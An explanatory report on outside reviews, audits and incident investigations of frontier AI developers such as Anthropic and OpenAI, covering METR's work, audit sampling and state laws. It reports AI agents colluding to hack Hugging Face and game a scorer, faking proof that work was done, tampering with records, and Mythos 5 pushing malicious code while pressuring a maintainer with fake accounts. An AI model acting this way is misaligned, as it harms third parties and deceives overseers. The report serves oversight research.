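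These grades come from the second of two versions. METR sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both versions on 27 April. In the original, METR judged the risk report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it dropped one significant issue and one minor one. The corrections made Anthropic's account of the survey accurate without improving the survey itself, and METR still called the evidence inadequate.

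METR recommends reading the original, which is sensible because someone who saw only the grades in the updated version might not realise that Anthropic had misreported its main piece of evidence.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. But most of that use came after Anthropic published its conclusion in February. METR could tell the public that the conclusion was probably right, but not that Anthropic had good grounds for its confidence at the time.

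METR suggested adding a survey answer for chances below 1%, surveying more people and using neutral wording. It also suggested reporting other measures, such as how the computing efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms changes over time.

### The August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment above "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

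The report also includes a review by Claude, for which Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. But Mythos 5 was one of the models the report covered, so a hidden flaw in the model could also have distorted its review. Claude may still be good at finding arithmetic errors and contradictions, but its approval shouldn't count as independent evidence that Claude is safe.

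METR's review of the misalignment chapter appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, since they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and none of the records behind it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up that the reviewers questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made small changes to the wording and methodology but did not change their conclusions.

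The chapter on research automation got a much closer look. Anthropic had written that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

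METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the expertise to judge that field. The corresponding chapter of the August report went to SecureBio instead. A reviewer of that chapter could examine the gap described in The Next Web's headline, which said that 133 million chats with contractors took place with the biological weapons filters switched off. The filters couldn't protect those chats, however well they do in tests.

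### Measuring the risk instead of reviewing the argument

A reviewer starts with the developer's argument and looks for weak links. That is relatively quick, and the public can read the argument and the criticism side by side. But the developer has already decided which questions to answer and which evidence to use.

METR took the other approach when it assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It asked how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up came from AI.

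METR estimated that by October the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain.

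Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, which a reviewer working from published results would have missed.

In another staff survey, conducted through informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR had also distrusted a survey that made the risk look small, which suggests that it was applying the same standard whichever way the results pointed.

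The measurement has weaknesses. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Improvement from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the result on trust.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the choice of reviewer matters more when redactions prevent anyone else from repeating the analysis.

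METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the findings with Anthropic's safety framework and concluded that the company already appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the framework. Without METR's measurement, the company would have faced less pressure to say where it stands.

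### Whether these reviews deserve trust

Critics can object that the developer picks its reviewer. Anthropic invited METR each time, and a company that dislikes harsh reviews can stop asking for them. Anthropic hasn't stopped so far, and METR received far more data later in the year even after calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May.

But METR has agreed every time that the risk was low, and nobody has yet seen how a developer would treat a reviewer who concluded that it was high, when the company would have much more at stake. METR also had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith, and has acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. It would help if a body other than management, such as a committee of the board, chose the reviewer and decided which chapters to submit.

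A review can also make a weak report look stronger than it is. A company could quote METR's agreement in May and leave out the reasons METR gave for rejecting the evidence. METR's separate grades make such selective quoting harder, as does an opening statement of what the reviewers saw, like the one Jurkovic and colleagues wrote.

The reports are still worth having. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes starting out sceptical and then finding that Anthropic had disclosed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. That favourable judgement depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst, which reviewers mostly can't check without access to internal records.

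Reviews, like tests, can come too late. METR's conclusion about the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models. Developers should share drafts early, and the reviewer should state at the top of the review which models the conclusion covers.

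## Auditing a whole company and checking that it keeps its own rules

An audit of a whole company covers all its models and the people who make decisions about them, whereas METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered one document about one model. The company's auditors judge how much danger it poses and, in a separate compliance review, check whether it followed its safety framework.

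Judging how dangerous a company is and checking whether it keeps its own rules can lead to opposite conclusions. A company may follow a weak framework and still be dangerous, or it may break a strict rule without doing any harm, as Anthropic probably did when it finished a round of tests three days late. Judging danger takes people who can test models and think like an attacker, while a compliance review is closer to accountancy and depends on finding out who approved what, and when.

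*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance, whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy, whether the framework is good enough. An auditor who assesses both should report the results separately. Otherwise a company can answer a finding that it broke a rule by arguing that the risk was low anyway.

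### Why an audit of one model can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still be wrong about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe several ways this happens:

- The auditor tests the main product, while a version built for one customer has weaker restrictions.
- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the results no longer describe the system people use.
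- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but helps with them when other software has it carry out a long chain of small steps.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware matters because every large training run uses a lot of it. If a developer can't account for a large share of its computing power, either it doesn't fully understand its own activities or it may be hiding some of them.

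### The steps of an audit

The first step is to fix the criteria. Suppose a framework promises that the safety case for a model will stay accurate after release. Nobody can test that promise as it stands, so someone has to break it down into controls, which are specific practices that an auditor can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give an example with five controls:

- Two named members of staff monitor the safety case.
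- The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting feedback from users.
- Staff review the threat model every quarter.
- The team meets to discuss the safety case after each release.

Under the proposal, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls. This saves the auditor time, but a company could choose controls it already meets. The auditor should check that the controls together cover the original promise, and settle any disagreement before looking at the records. The audit report should list any promises too vague to turn into controls, such as a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts.

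Next, the auditor lists the decisions the audit will cover. For a one-year audit, that could be every decision to continue a training run, give staff a new model, release a model or grant an exception to a rule. The list has to include decisions about models the public never saw.

The third step is to gather records and interview staff. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company means to govern itself, and approval emails show whether a procedure exists. To learn whether people follow it, the auditor has to talk to engineers, read their messages and watch them work through a case from start to finish. The auditor can then check what people said against system logs. Staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, or because a delayed launch would reduce the value of their shares, so the auditor should interview them in private.

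The fourth step is to test a sample of decisions against the controls. The fifth is to grade the findings, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. An auditor also needs a grade for "could not determine", or missing evidence will tend to count in the company's favour. Grades are more useful if the auditor also records how serious each breach was and whether it was part of a pattern, because a missing signature matters much less than a missing test.

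The company then gets a chance to respond to the draft. It may have a document the auditor overlooked, and an audit that gets basic facts wrong won't be credible. But the company should be able to correct facts without negotiating the conclusions. One way to keep corrections separate from negotiation is to publish a list of what changed after the company saw the draft.

The auditor's report should set out the scope, the evidence, the conclusions and how much confidence readers can have in them. The board can receive the full version and the public a redacted one. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw that conclusion when an assumption stops being true. For instance, a finding that a model is safe with its current filters should lapse when the company changes them.

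Finally, the auditor returns to check whether the company has fixed the problems. Checking a fresh sample is better than rechecking the same cases, because staff can easily fix the examples in the report without fixing the practice that produced them. The company can give itself a stronger incentive to fix problems by deciding before the audit which launches or training runs it will delay if it fails in an important area.

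### How many decisions to check

Suppose that 5% of a company's decisions broke a rule. If an auditor draws one decision at random, the chance that it is clean is 95%. If they draw 59, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.8%. The auditor therefore has a slightly better than 95% chance of catching at least one breach. In general:

Chance of catching at least one breach = 1 − (1 − share of decisions that broke a rule)^(number drawn)

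Rarer breaches need much larger samples.

| Share of decisions that broke a rule | Number to draw for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number is roughly 3 divided by the share, or 60 for a share of 5% and 300 for 1%.

A company can break its own rules even if an auditor finds no breaches in a sample of its decisions. If 1% of the decisions were breaches, a random sample of 59 would include none of them 55% of the time. The auditor should report what breach rate the sample was large enough to detect, so that readers don't take "we found no breaches" to mean there were none.

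The formula assumes a very large number of decisions, so the auditor can draw a smaller sample when the number is small. If a company made 200 decisions and ten of them broke a rule, a sample of 51 would be enough. But a developer makes only a handful of decisions each year about releasing its most powerful models, and a single bad one could be a disaster. It makes more sense to read all of those and sample only routine matters, such as how staff handled thousands of alerts from a monitor.

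The arithmetic also holds only if every breach left a record. Suppose a company made 1,000 decisions and 50 of them, or 5%, broke a rule. In 40 of the 50, employees skipped the required review, so they never logged the decision. The log has 960 entries, and only 10 of them are breaches. An auditor who draws 59 entries has about a 47% chance of catching a breach, instead of 95%. If none of the 50 breaches were logged, the auditor could read every entry and find none of them.

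Because a larger sample can't solve this problem, the auditor has to compare the log with records kept for other reasons, such as bills for computing power, software records of when a model went into use, and lists of who had access to it. If those records show that a model ran for two weeks without an approval in the log, that is a finding in itself. Employees may also know about decisions that nobody wrote down. Brundage and his co-authors suggest protecting staff who come forward, and even paying rewards for evidence of undisclosed computing. They also think auditors should hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

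The auditor must also draw the sample, because the formula doesn't apply to records the company picked, however many there are. OpenAI, for example, picked the first transcripts it gave METR and Redwood.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR tried a company-level risk assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it examined whether the AI agents these companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. METR did not check whether the companies kept to their safety frameworks.

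METR describes a procedure with five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning.
2. It supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was speeding up or slowing down.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
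5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

METR added published documents, results from its own tests, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It then sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

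The companies saw an advance draft of the public report but had no right to approve it. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, in which some companies could review and approve its evaluation reports.

But any company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also leave after seeing METR's private report about them, which gave them leverage. A simple improvement would be to announce the participants at the start, so that the public would know if one left.

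METR is unusually open about how these terms affected its work. It says that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the decision to offer a silent exit as well as smaller choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report mentions redactions only where METR thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note.

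These choices all favour the companies, and a customer or regulator would very much like the comparison METR avoided. None of the choices is scandalous, though. Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the pilot is better evidence about the general state of the industry than about any one developer.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of a single model at release. But periodic assessments also go out of date. When METR published its findings in May, it already expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

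METR researchers have also helped stress-test the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and the tests revealed weaknesses at both companies.

### Who should check compliance, and how thoroughly

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside compliance reviews, but Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance for conducting them. Their own guidance draws on other industries, where research suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Employees also sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

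No existing type of firm is ideal for compliance reviews. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo know the technology but, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. Homewood and his co-authors therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review, with an evaluator as its subcontractor.

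Law firms are good at interviewing people and gathering evidence. In many places, attorney-client privilege may also protect what they find, which appeals to companies that fear lawsuits. This is a drawback for the public, because a company could learn that it broke its rules and keep the evidence confidential.

The guidance describes three levels of ambition, which companies can mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
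|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar records | Adds internal procedures and staff interviews | Adds daily communications and technical records |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A small set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
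| If the company fails | No delays | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and his co-authors think that leading developers could manage either of the first two on their first attempt. The minimalist version seems hardly worth doing, because a company could choose a convenient moment, show an accounting firm some high-level documents, change nothing and announce that it had passed an outside review. According to the guidance itself, such documents offer limited assurance that anybody follows the rules. Staff interviews are the most valuable addition in the second column, because they can reveal breaches that nobody logged.

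A weakness of annual reviews is that staff may behave better when they know the reviewers are coming. Reviews triggered by a major release or incident would encourage this better behaviour at the most dangerous moments. But they could also delay the release, so companies are likely to resist them. A yearly review that also covers every major release since the previous review would be a reasonable compromise.

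Outside reviews can create security risks too. Homewood and his co-authors cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But compliance reviewers don't usually need the most dangerous material. They can establish that a test took place, and who approved the result, without a copy of the model's weights.

Anthropic commissions a check about once a year of whether it follows its own rules, but none of OpenAI's embedded assessors checks this at OpenAI. The public therefore has much less evidence about whether developers follow their frameworks than about what their models can do.

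### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit and a three-year audit can both end with the finding "we found no serious problems". To make the difference clear, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage leads AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations could gain money or influence from more auditing, so they have a stake in arguing for it. But the levels are useful even to a sceptic, because they specify what each kind of audit can miss.

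| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in written policies | Differences between the documents and what people do | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
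| 3. High | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

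The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected the second level to become possible by mid-2026. With early investment, they thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They think governments may one day need the fourth level to verify an agreement between the United States and China, because each side would assume the other was trying to cheat.

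Reviewers at the first level can't detect differences between a company's documents and its behaviour, which a compliance review exists to find. A serious review therefore needs at least the second level, which includes decision records and interviews, so the minimalist review above would not be enough.

METR's assessment of the four companies seems to lie between the first two levels. METR looked beyond individual models and had a lot of private information, but the companies supplied much of it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to the second level and is meant to be ongoing, like the third. But Anthropic keeps some material off limits, whereas an auditor at the third level can examine anything.

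### What the law requires

Neither California nor New York requires the leading developers to hire an auditor to check their safety frameworks, but it can now be illegal for them to break those frameworks. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, though a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

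Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor or a court could then compare the two versions.

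New York's RAISE Act imposes very similar duties. Amendments to the Act became law on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Under the amendments published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue, so an outsider who discovers a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act.

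The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither New York's nor California's final law includes this requirement, although a California working group on AI policy had recommended outside audits.

Without an audit requirement, these fines for broken promises may lead companies to make fewer promises, or to word them so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. The fines may also discourage companies from commissioning reviews that could produce evidence against them. Legislators could encourage such reviews by reducing the penalty for a company that finds a breach through an independent audit, reports it and repairs it.

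California came closer to regulating audits in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the two laws regulate the auditors and don't require any developer to hire one. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the mistaken impression that audits are now compulsory.

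From 2029, anyone in California who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, checking whether a developer does so would probably count as auditing compliance with state law. An organisation that helped to write a framework might then be unable to audit it, so advisers should consider early which role they want.

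SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials, called Independent Verification Organizations. Companies have some incentive to use auditors because, under one of the new laws, an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to speed up parts of the system by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these auditors inside leading AI companies.

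A California law that Newsom signed the day after SB 813 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). The state doesn't require outside audits of models that might help to make a biological weapon.

The third draft of the European Union's code of practice recommended that developers themselves assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. In the US, the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would create a federal AI regulator within the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

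### Too few auditors or too few willing companies

In a public exchange in 2024, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet audit whether the company followed its procedures. METR replied that it was short of staff and could not promise to test every leading company thoroughly at short notice, but it thought the companies' reluctance to provide access and information was a bigger obstacle. It said some useful work needed few people, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

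The events of 2026 mostly support METR. Once companies offered more access, METR assessed four of them within a few months and later placed six people inside Anthropic. A smaller version of this work was probably possible in 2024. Companies have also become friendlier to outside checks. KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported California's two laws on auditors. But those laws don't require an audit, so supporting them commits the companies to fairly little, and OpenAI still gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had asked for.

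The Anthropic employee's point has become stronger as access has improved. METR lacks the expertise to review biological and chemical risks, and its reviews can take months. It has been hiring researchers and operations staff and has made some contractors full-time, but it is still a small organisation, and it is now working at both Anthropic and OpenAI while planning another industry assessment.

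A shortage of qualified people probably limits audits more than money does. Auditors need to understand the most advanced models, know how to conduct an audit and have no ties to the companies. METR's roughly $71 million in new commitments would, in theory, pay for about 70 audits at the second assurance level. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and rapid growth in the number of auditors, but warn that growing too fast could lower their quality.

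Companies could quickly ease the shortage for compliance reviews, because much of the work doesn't need an AI researcher. An accountant can check whether an approval came before a release, and call in an evaluator only when the answer depends on what a test result means.

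## Investigating a safety incident from outside

Audits mostly cover decisions that did no visible harm. After a serious incident, outsiders can study how a model and its safeguards behaved when something went wrong. But the developer controls most of the evidence and may soon have to defend itself in court.

### Questions and the access they require

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, METR proposed a standard response to such incidents. Developers would log them systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

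METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The newsletter secureainow describes some of them in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the right answer to a problem and widened its margin of error so that its own result would look less suspicious.

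METR could include only the incidents it knew about, so its count of 44 isn't a rate. That is a good argument for keeping a log, because without one an investigator can't tell whether a failure is new or has happened before with milder results.

An investigation has five main questions to answer, and each needs different access:

| Question | What investigators need |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Complete transcripts of the agents' work, and interviews with staff |
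| Why did the model act this way? | Its written reasoning, and the ability to run it in similar situations |
| Did training encourage it? | Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour; ideally, experiments that remove part of the data |
| Could it happen again, or go further? | The ability to run every model involved, and records of other incidents |
| Will the repair work? | The company's planned changes, and a way to test them against the original failure |

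In its proposal, METR asks for most of this access. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations early on to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents being tested were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

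Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

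Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents' aim was to get the benchmark's solutions. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' reasoning, concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The victim of an attack can record what the agents did, but finding out why usually requires the developer's transcripts.

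### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out that investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The benchmark did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

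The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore describe what happened and how the agents reasoned about it, but they could not investigate most of the other questions in METR's proposal.

The investigation also covered only a short period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May and kept compromising the company's own systems after 13 July.

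On their third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts to add to OpenAI's original selection. OpenAI had found the additional transcripts with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. To look for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but they could see a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had small pieces missing. Other investigators should run the same check.

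The investigators also corrected mistakes during the extra visits. Until the third visit, they thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. A report written after the planned two days would probably have got this wrong.

The most serious gap was that the investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it meant that nobody outside could change one detail of the situation and see whether the model still joined the attack. OpenAI could have kept a copy on an isolated machine for supervised experiments.

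The three investigators also had more text than they could read in six days. Each would have had to finish about 72 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts a day, and many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis because about 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on it. Its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they described. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents also made more ordinary errors. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

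METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis, or that agents had altered the message board or their own transcripts. Over 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious experiments in falsifying records, but the investigators found no sign of anything more ambitious. They thought successful large-scale tampering was unlikely, partly because they would have expected to find some half-successful attempts as well.

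An investigator in the same position could reduce the risk by giving a sample of transcripts to another developer's model and comparing the answers. People should also read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full, because otherwise they will see only the passages that the AI reader picks out as interesting.

### Whether a redacted report can be independent

Critics argued that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can edit it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, which would have interested anyone looking for the cause.

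OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. These changes are harder to defend than the redactions, which are visible in the text, because readers can't tell where a sentence used to be harsher.

The investigators replied to this kind of criticism in the report. They stood by their findings despite the pressure not to deter other companies, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text said otherwise. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions freely and handing over more data when asked.

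The critics are right that this falls well short of an air-crash investigation, in which the airline can't decide what the investigators examine. But the published report was unflattering to OpenAI, and it corrected the public account of what the agents were trying to do. The agreed scope limited the report more than the redactions did, because redaction only hides findings from the public, while nobody makes findings on questions that are out of scope. An investigator with limited bargaining power should probably accept some redaction in exchange for the right to examine training and repairs.

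### Two analyses of the Mythos 5 incident

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests. It had given agents a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. AISI reported in August that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

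In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI had run the test, so it had the transcripts and could still use the model, which made experiments possible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation as a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real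 people*. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often said that going ahead would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in those same situations.

Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic also restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%.

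These experiments help with a problem in every investigation of this kind. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason. When researchers have looked into alarming behaviour in the past, they have mostly found a benign reason. The obvious one for Mythos 5 was that it thought everyone involved was simulated, as it often wrote in its reasoning. But the attacks continued after the researchers gave it evidence to the contrary, which makes that explanation much weaker. Järviniemi et al. advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to be in a simulation.

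The two organisations have different interests, so their agreement that Mythos 5 was unusually aggressive is some evidence that it was. They disagree about why newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists improved training and greater awareness of being tested as the competing explanations. If awareness is the main reason, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

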